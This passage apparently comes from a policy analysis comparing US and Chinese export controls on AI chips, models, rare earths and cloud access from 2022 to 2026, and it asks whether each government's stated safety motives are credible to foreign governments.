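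The argument about Huawei is serious, because a ban that builds up a competitor may leave the United States with less influence and no more security. The fee is harder to defend on security grounds. It may discourage a few purchases by raising the price, but the limit on shipments already restricts purchases directly. Lutnick's remark about magnets is even more damaging, because it ties the control to a trade deal.

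In January 2026 Congress was considering limits on China's remote access to chips while the administration was reopening sales. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, concluded that this sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai found American intentions clearer. They described the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's last major chip control, as largely defensive, and the measures of Trump's second term as "more aggressive and transactional". They suggested that a country's ability to train its own leading models might come to depend on White House approval. They work at only one university centre, but they evidently distinguish between American controls, and Trump's bargaining worsened their view of American motives.

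### Turning the chips down

The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200 rather than welcoming the chips as a concession. In July 2025 regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, and in the following weeks officials pressed companies to explain why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. Officials were similarly unenthusiastic about the H200, and by November 2026 there were few Chinese orders for it, as Treasury secretary Bessent acknowledged.

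Chinese developers badly wanted Nvidia's chips, but their government distrusted the United States enough to accept slower progress in AI so that it would depend less on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Lutnick had just said that the sales were meant to create that dependence. But the Chinese government clearly wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei too. The 25% charge, the paperwork, and the option of renting better chips in other countries may also have reduced orders.

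China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the chip rules. The state set up its main semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and announced the *Made in China 2025* industrial plan a year later. American controls cannot have caused those decisions, but they probably made them more urgent. The fund's third phase, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the first two combined. In April 2025, days after the H20 ban became public, Xi told the Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI and build a system of hardware and software under its own control. Before 2022, Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia could treat such appeals as patriotic advice, but since then they have had a commercial reason to follow them, because they might lose their foreign supplier.

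### Rare earths

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the trade law professor Cui, sets out the events of autumn 2025. On 29 September the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklist to any company in which listed firms together held at least 50%. Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published several new controls, including Announcement 61, which covered certain rare-earth items outside China.

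Announcement 61 closely resembled American law, and Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* matches its main clauses with American ones. China had complained for years about long-arm jurisdiction, but was now exercising it over the AI supply chain. It claimed authority over foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the United States claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. It also claimed authority over foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths above a small share of their value. A guide from the legal publisher Chambers describes a 50% ownership rule in the announcement, like the one the Americans had just introduced. The ministry reserved case-by-case review for rare earths that would go into making the most advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses.

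The companion measure, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 62 号* (2025), or Announcement 62, required exporters to get permission before sharing technology for mining and refining rare earths, making magnets from them or recycling them. Exporters also needed a licence for ordinary goods and services if they knew these would substantially help such work abroad. Like the American limits on chipmaking equipment, the measure helps preserve a chokepoint by making it harder for other countries to build their own supply. The ministry cited national security and national interests as its reasons.

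The controls did not last long in practice. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and on 7 November China suspended Announcements 61 and 62 and four others until 10 November 2026, citing an agreement between the two countries' trade negotiators. The United States suspended its own 50% rule for a year. Chambers advised companies to keep complying anyway, because China had not abolished the announcements. If the H200 fee is evidence that American controls serve purposes besides security, this exchange is similar evidence about China's.

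### The draft catalogue of October 2026

China next proposed export controls on AI itself. In July 2026 TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was consulting large AI and semiconductor companies about export controls on strategically important technology. On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. They proposed to add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. They would prohibit the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

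The draft bans exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It also bans exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure, according to an Associated Press report in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Models with two trillion or more parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could require a licence, as could models with certain world-leading capabilities. The report names two Chinese models above that size, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. The restricted list includes tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities and several techniques for designing AI and memory chips.

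The commerce ministry explained the revision in written answers to journalists, published in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Its first reason for the AI controls was safety. It said technology for generating malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or government networks, and would endanger China and humanity if terrorists or other malicious groups obtained it. The ministry wanted to prevent misuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Its second reason, an odd one for export controls, was to encourage open-source development and international sharing. It added that the revision was routine and did not target any country.

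The ministry reconciled sharing with control by treating the same restricted model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users:

| How a developer supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export licence |
| Publishing the model for anyone to download | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
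| Installing it on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Other local installation abroad | Ordinary export licence |

Technology already in the public domain is exempt from the rules, so developers need no permission for models they have already released. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) highlighted this exemption and the automatic licences for future open releases. The ministry also promised to ease exports for joint research, for chips made for Chinese firms in foreign factories, and for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted.

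These were only proposals, open for public comment until 15 November, but one part of the announcement applied immediately. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires exporters of the listed technologies to register beforehand, even if an export is already under way, and to report the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. China had gained what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect before deciding how far to use the chokepoint effect.

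### Did outsiders believe the safety claim?

Outside commentators mostly attributed the draft to motives other than safety. The Associated Press quoted Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who saw a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty, and Gary Ng of the French bank Natixis, who spoke of a world fragmenting in trade, investment and access to technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the proposals as limiting transfers of tools that China considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) said that Beijing was not cutting off the supply of its models but was making clear that it could, and raised concern about the foreign start-ups and research institutions that had come to rely on them.

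These people are journalists and market analysts, and governments may have judged the draft differently. Still, they looked for the strategic interest behind China's stated security concerns, just as China had done with American ones.

In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan said that China's export control catalogue protects the country's economic and technological interests and prevents foreigners from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technologies. Other experts said the controls would prevent core technology from flowing abroad, now that China exports technology as well as importing it. One researcher, Zhao Qiuyan, described the AI listings as a way to prevent proliferation and protect international peace. But Global Times did little to make the argument about human control, even though it is an official newspaper and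 was addressing foreigners.

The safety claim is more convincing for some items than for others. A government worried about misuse could be expected to ban exports of tools that write malicious code, and the draft's ban on exporting certain technology for handling dangerous pathogens fits the same concern. The solar panel controls, however, are clearly not a response to AI risk. The ministry justified them by the growing use of solar technology in spacecraft and defence. Their presence in the same document suggests that the catalogue is a general tool for managing valuable technology, and that officials added a safety argument where they had one.

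The two-trillion-parameter models are the hardest case, and the exemptions count against the safety explanation. Online access is the easiest form of supply to police, so leaving it unlicensed makes sense. Publication is the hardest, since the malicious groups the ministry warned about could also download the model. Yet under the draft, publication gets an automatic licence, while a developer needs an ordinary one to install the same model for a single foreign customer. A government whose main aim was to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands would roughly reverse those two requirements.

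A more charitable explanation is that the ministry may think today's open models are not yet dangerous enough to justify losing the benefits of openness, and may want a licensing system in place before they are. Even an automatic licence requires the developer to tell the government about a release, and officials could later stop making it automatic. Such a system would be a sensible precaution, but it would also create the power that the Straits Times columnist described, and an observer can't yet tell whether the government wants the precaution or the power. Nine days after the draft, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that an account linked to state television had announced clearance for both companies to take their models abroad and told the industry to carry on as usual. The announcement calmed foreign customers, but it also reminded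 them that their access depended on the Chinese government's permission.

### The five features in both countries

The five features from the previous section allow a comparison between the American chip rules and the two sets of Chinese controls.

| Feature | United States: chip rules, 2022 to January 2026 | China: rare-earth controls and draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Military threats and human rights, later technological superiority | National security and interests; for AI, also human control |
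| Target | Countries, and companies based in them | Mostly technologies, whatever the destination |
| Limits on own firms | Lost sales abroad, no limit on training at home | Lost sales abroad, no limit on training at home |
| Consultation | Comments after the 2022 rule took effect, none required in 2026 | A month of comments on the catalogue, but registration at once |
| Trade for money or concessions | H20 and H200 sales for a share of revenue | Rare-earth controls suspended in a trade truce |

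On paper, China does better on the first two features. It claims a safety purpose for its AI controls, which the United States did not do for its 2022 rules, and it defines what it restricts mainly by technology and capability. Neither advantage is worth very much, partly because a safety purpose is easy to announce. The United States also wrote its rules around its one main rival in AI, whereas China sells models to the whole world, so a rule that names no country gives China leverage over all its customers at once. The offer of easier exports within the World AI Cooperation Organization shows how China could favour friendly countries without having to name any as enemies.

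China also consulted more, at least at home. The ministry said it had heard the views of major companies before publishing the draft, and it then invited public comments. In 2022 the American Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for comments, but only after its restrictions had begun, citing urgency. Neither government seems to have negotiated its controls in advance with the foreign states they would affect, though bargaining followed.

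The most informative of the five features is that neither set of controls limits what the government's own developers may build. Both sets cost domestic companies sales, so the two governments take something seriously, but a government would accept that loss as readily to keep its lead as to prevent a catastrophe. Both governments have had separate rules for domestic developers. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made American developers report on their largest training runs, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. China requires companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment, although its regulators have concentrated on political content. A foreign government could judge the ministry's claim about human control better by finding out whether China lets its own companies and security services build tools that write malicious code than by looking at the ban on exporting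 them.

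## How did allies and other states react to being ranked for chip access?

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 covered China and a few dozen other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS extended them to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any other country, with exceptions that depended mainly on where the buyer's parent company was headquartered. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the ranking was never applied. But about 120 governments, many of them friendly to the United States, had already seen how much it trusted them with AI.

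### Three groups of countries

Buyers in 18 favoured places could get the best chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass them on. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose them, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that advanced security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States.

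Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom group, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. Everyone else was in the middle, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), noted that this middle group mixed close allies with countries that American officials had long suspected of helping buyers evade controls. Gibson Dunn listed Cyprus, an EU member, in the bottom group with Russia and North Korea.

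BIS rationed the middle group by adding up the performance scores of the chips. A limit of 790 million allows about 50,000 Nvidia H200s.

| Route for the middle group | Limit on total performance score | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
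| Approved national data-centre operator, per company per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. The White House expected them to make up the overwhelming majority of purchases, especially by universities and hospitals. For larger orders, BIS would normally grant licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards.

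Data-centre operators could go well beyond the cap if BIS approved them. A company from the United States or a favoured country could get a single approval to build almost anywhere, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in those countries and put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American firm with two million chips could have put 140,000 in Poland, nearly three times Poland's basic cap. A Polish firm could apply for approval, but only for one country at a time, and its government needed an arrangement with Washington.

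*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the conditions for operators. Many concerned theft. Server rooms could not have windows, and a site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet their staff and limit how fast data could leave the machines that held the most advanced models. They also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, report Chinese investors, and follow American restrictions on investing in China even if they were not American.

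The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. BIS would by default deny licences for companies based outside the favoured group, though favoured companies could store controlled weights in secure facilities in middle-group countries. The control extended to models that foreigners had trained on chips made with American technology, which in Gibson Dunn's view left few advanced closed models outside it. Foreigners could still use the most advanced models online.

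### Safety reasons in the text

BIS gave catastrophic misuse much more space than it had in 2022. It cited American intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction. It warned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep the model's abilities permanently and could more easily remove the developer's safeguards. Loss of human control over AI was still not among its main concerns, though it quoted a presidential memorandum on the unintended harm that poorly protected AI systems could do.

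BIS also wanted the technology to spread in stages, so that people could understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the most advanced weights and largest chip clusters were available everywhere. It set the limits for approved national operators about twelve months behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

But a twelve-month delay also keeps other countries behind. BIS treated technological leadership as a requirement of national security, and the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. The rule did not require American developers to spend the extra time on safety.

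### What Europeans objected to

The rule split the European Union, putting ten members in the favoured group and leaving out seventeen. The European Commission objected the same day. Its vice-president for technology and its trade commissioner said in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, describing this as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

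In a question to the Commission, members of the European Parliament argued that sorting member states into tiers threatened the single market and the EU's common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). EU law normally lets goods move freely between member states, but a company could have needed an American licence to move chips from Germany to Poland. A data centre in Germany would not have qualified for Germany's exemption if its parent company was based in Poland.

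DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, complained that the United States was treating EU members and NATO allies unequally. Science|Business also reported worries that the limits would derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers (*European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*, 2025).

These complaints are about status, sovereignty and cost, not about the aim of keeping dangerous models from terrorists or chips from hostile armies. Latvia, which was in the middle group, went further. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained the planned American limits as a way to prevent re-export, and supported Europe's own controls on AI and chips because Russia might use these technologies in its war against Ukraine. Latvia has an unusually strong reason to fear Russia, so other middle-group countries may have been less sympathetic. Officials also lose little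 by endorsing a safety aim in general terms. Still, if the Europeans had thought the security argument was a sham, they would probably have said so, and they mostly argued that it did not apply to them.

The European statements are a poor guide to opinion in Asia or the Gulf. Israel and Singapore could complain about their status much as Poland did, but India and Malaysia had no common market for the rule to divide. The Gulf monarchies had the money to build enormous data centres, so the size of the cap probably mattered more to them than the insult of a lower rank. Their later deals with Washington were about large quantities of chips.

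### From a published ranking to separate deals

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, it objected to the burden on American companies and the diplomatic damage. The research firm Kharon quotes BIS as saying that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". This comes close to conceding the allies' point, but the new administration also had its own reasons to criticise its predecessor, and American chip companies wanted the sales.

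On the same day, BIS warned industry that using certain AI chips from Huawei, the main alternative supplier, risked violating American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A government in the middle group could now expect to buy more American chips, but its companies faced a greater legal risk if they bought Chinese ones.

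The administration then negotiated with countries separately. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

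The EU's access to chips became part of a trade agreement. In a joint statement in August 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, the EU said it would buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips and adopt American security standards to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". This condition was similar in purpose to the Diffusion Rule's, but it applied to the EU as a whole. The EU's acceptance of it fits the view that Europeans had minded the ranking more than the security aim. But the EU also wanted lower American tariffs, so its agreement is weak evidence that it thought the terms were fair.

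In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an export programme for American AI. Groups of companies would propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government would support the chosen packages with financing and diplomacy. The programme is meant to persuade countries to buy more of the American technology that the rule had rationed. A customer that buys the whole package may find it harder to switch suppliers than one that buys only chips.

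BIS was slow to issue a general replacement for the rule. It sent one to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule was still on the books, and companies could not be sure which parts applied. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release announcing the rescission was a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At the end of May 2026, BIS clarified that the 2023 licence requirement for companies from embargoed countries operating abroad still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this was because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

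BIS rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026. It restored the earlier country-based licence requirements and added five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS abolished the control on model weights but kept its claim to authority over foreign-made chips sent anywhere in the world. The United States therefore kept much of its legal power over the chip trade but dropped the part of the rule most clearly connected to catastrophic misuse.

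### Predictable access or a ranking of friends?

The best defence of the Diffusion Rule is that countries knew in advance what they could buy and how to get more. BIS published three years of limits to give industry some predictability. A government could double its country's cap by making an agreement with Washington, and companies could get much larger allowances by securing their data centres. A small country with little to offer in a negotiation might well prefer published limits to separate deals, though a rich Gulf state has more reason to prefer the deals.

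The rule set out how a middle country could double its cap but not how it could join the favoured 18. BIS gave no figures beyond 2027 and cut the usual length of a chip licence from four years to one. The national cap stayed fixed while the allowance for each approved national operator grew eightfold, so a country that refused American conditions would have fallen further behind each year. Gibson Dunn saw the conditions as an incentive for middle-group countries to align technologically with the United States in the long run.

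The rule did rank friendly countries, as critics charged. The ranking would have been easier to defend if it had depended only on how well each country protected chips and model weights, because any government could then have worked to improve its position. But BIS also considered whether a country's firms would advance American and allied interests, and a neutral country such as Switzerland could do badly on that test even with excellent export controls.

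The five features give a mixed picture of the rule's motives. Its stated purposes included preventing catastrophic misuse and preserving American leadership. It controlled items based on their capability, but applied the controls mainly based on nationality. It also restricted American companies, which had to keep half their computing power at home and protect weights stored abroad. But keeping computing power at home also serves American dominance, and neither requirement limited what the companies could train in the United States. Approved operators could let foreign customers run models on their chips, and under a small, more even-handed clause, BIS would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

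Consultation was better than for the 2022 chip rules. The White House said it had spent ten months talking to allies, companies and members of Congress, and BIS allowed four months for comments before companies had to comply. Virkkunen and Šefčovič had raised their concerns with the Biden administration, which left the ranking as it was.

The Diffusion Rule compares best with later arrangements in that it did less to trade chip access for money or concessions. It charged no fee, and most of its conditions, such as secure buildings and controls on re-export, would help prevent theft and misuse. The White House also wanted governments to align their clean energy efforts, which is harder to explain as a safety measure. The later arrangements still included security requirements, but the EU's came with a promise to buy $40 billion worth of chips. Although the rule was the one that offended America's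 allies, an outside government would have more reason to see a safety motive in it than in the EU deal.

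## Do cloud customer checks and remote-access rules cause less resentment than chip bans?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia. This loophole dated from January 2009, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

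A government can require cloud providers to check who their customers are, or to get a licence before serving some of them. The United States proposed customer checks in 2024 and imposed a licence requirement in November 2026. Checks probably cause less resentment among most customers, since those who pass keep their access, but their governments may also mind who receives the information.

### The 2024 proposal

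On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American companies that rent out computing power. The rule relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, in this case over malicious cyber activity. Trump had ordered the identity checks on his last full day in office in January 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and vanishing before investigators could trace them. Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report the training of AI models.

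A provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. It would also have had to make its foreign resellers run the same checks. It would have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign, so some of the burden would have fallen on Americans.

Under the proposal, if a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, the cloud provider would have had 15 days to report it. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The proposal would also have let the commerce secretary ban or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country whose residents often used American cloud services for cyberattacks.

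The department took comments until 29 April 2024, but Biden left office without issuing a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the training reports, but not his own 2021 order on identity checks.

### Less harsh, more intrusive

Suppose a state-backed laboratory in India wanted to rent enough American computing power to train a leading model. A ban would stop it. Under the 2024 proposal it could go ahead, but American officials would soon know what it was doing. The Indian government might well prefer that to a ban. Still, the laboratory's plans could be a commercial or even a military secret. The cloud company it was paying would be passing them to a foreign government, and India would get no such reports about American laboratories.

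Reports on foreign cloud customers are an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. They also make it easier to cut customers off later, because they show whom to cut off. The 2024 proposal included powers to require reports and to cut customers off, so foreign customers had reason to see the checks as more than paperwork.

The training reports were also the part of the proposal most useful for preventing a catastrophe, since nobody can examine a dangerous training run without knowing about it. They were fairly even-handed too, since Biden's order also made American developers report their own largest runs, although cloud providers would report the runs of foreign customers.

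### Customer lists as a condition of sale

Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition for selling chips such as the H200 to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, an exporter that wants case-by-case review must describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also list any intended remote users located in, or with parent companies based in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

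For a Chinese cloud company, that list would cover nearly every customer. The exporter would in effect give American officials a directory of the Chinese developers who planned to use the chips. BIS said it would routinely confirm such information by any methods it considered appropriate.

The conditions also cover the models that customers train on the chips. A cloud company and its customers may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would seem to stop a Chinese developer from training a model on rented H200s and then publishing its weights, because that would transfer them to everyone. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the condition could matter a lot if BIS enforced it that way.

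These checks are meant to keep the chips from armed forces, intelligence services and weapons programmes, and a government would be careless to allow the sales without asking who would use the chips. But Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, so they were unlikely to welcome a licence that required some of the information a backdoor might collect in secret.

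### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 16 November 2026 leaves the old advice on cloud computing partly in place, because it controls chips rather than the rental of computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

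The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Thai data centre buys chips for Thai customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, it may then need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. The control also has no minimum threshold for American content, whereas many American export controls exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of it.

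The threshold is a total performance score of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Such a cluster, working on 16-bit numbers, can do at most 7.5×10¹⁷ operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second.

At that speed, it would take about ten months to match the 2×10²⁵ operations behind GPT-4, and over four years to reach the 10²⁶ in the 2024 proposal. Real clusters are slower. The rule therefore affects Chinese customers who are nowhere near training a leading model. But 760 chips is far more than someone needs to run a finished model for a harmful purpose. The threshold is better suited to limiting China's overall computing power than to catching the most dangerous projects.

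BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it thought they posed less of a threat. The exemption makes the rule milder but probably also more intrusive, since a provider that wants to use it has to know what its customers are doing with the chips. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

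Centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements are contestable. An operator who relied on the 2009 advice could reasonably feel cheated.

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in such countries to have advanced chips made abroad without a licence.

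Companies based in the United States do not need the new country licence if BIS gets monthly reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs permission to import chips that an American competitor can install nearby without it. This makes some sense as a precaution against smuggling, because American courts and regulators can take action against the American company more easily. It also gives American companies an advantage in five growing markets.

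In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 export control law to remote access. BIS could then require a licence for renting remote access to chips, even if no chip was transferred. Foreign data centres would probably find a law harder to get changed than rules that an agency can reinterpret fairly easily.

### Why then?

The stated purpose was to keep American computing power from helping foreign armies and spies, and to stop companies from using third countries to get around the existing chip rules. Few people doubt that this loophole existed, but the timing is more suspicious.

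The rule came out as Trump left for Asia and took effect on the day of his meeting with Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored Nvidia chip smuggling. It added that Trump often makes punitive threats over technology before meetings with Beijing.

Much of the pressure concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that it channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over ties to a former Megaspeed executive the week before the rule, but has since returned. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille,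 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

The scandal can't explain the whole rule, because officials and companies had been expecting it for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule and that it could help answer the department's critics. Domestic pressure probably affected the rule's timing more than whether it was issued. The drafting was also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

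None of this is strong evidence of coercion, because a government would want to look tough during a smuggling scandal whether it sincerely feared Chinese military AI or wanted to keep China poor. But the timing makes it harder for foreigners to believe that the rule came from a careful assessment of danger.

The United States had a gentler option for at least one of the five countries. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, urged the commerce secretary in October 2025 to act against smuggling through Malaysia. He credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down. He suggested giving them guidance and information, helping them screen the owners of new data centres, and perhaps speeding up customs clearance for chips with technical protection against diversion. A year later BIS put Malaysia on the list. The two approaches are compatible, and BIS may have decided that help alone was too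 slow, but Malaysia could fairly ask what it had gained from its crackdown.

### China objects

China's reaction was at least as hostile as its reaction to the first chip controls. Xinhua reported that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "typical economic coercion". Guo also said it was stretching the idea of national security, suppressing China's high-tech industries and interfering with normal trade between China and other countries. The complaint about trade fits the new rule particularly well, since a contract between a Thai data centre and a Chinese customer may now need American permission. China's rare-earth controls had claimed a similar power over foreign companies a year earlier.

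China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it also asked for talks. It said the curbs broke agreements between the two leaders and put the global chip supply at risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A trade truce was due to end in January, so both governments had reason to strengthen their bargaining positions. Still, Chinese officials evidently did not treat limits on rented chips as milder than limits on imported ones.

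### Singapore offers to help

Singapore responded differently. Its digital and trade ministries said the country was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies that used it to evade other countries' laws (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). They wanted "trusted access" to chips for legitimate companies. The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore used the chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026).

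The two governments were soon negotiating. CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) reported that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met US under secretary of commerce Jeffrey Kessler on 17 November, and that they agreed to work out practical arrangements for Singaporean users. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation on 1 December and said the country could shape a standard for trusted AI data centres.

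Thailand was similarly accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared for the rule, did not want American goods to reach China through Thailand, and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment. Earlier in the year, Ang recounts, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry requested by the FBI and found server racks missing their chips. Three days before the rule, Malaysia announced that it was checking whether companies had re-exported imported chips, and whether they had done so legally.

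The Southeast Asian governments were much more polite about the new rule than the European Commission had been about the Diffusion Rule. They may have resented it less, but they had other reasons to be polite. Singapore and its neighbours were answering an accusation about smuggling, backed by a well-known case, and a protest about sovereignty could have looked like a defence of the smugglers. They also had more to lose, because BIS had threatened trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, and a small country with a large data-centre industry has good reason to keep its complaints private. Brazil is larger and less dependent on this business, so its government may not feel the same way.

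### Are checks easier to accept?

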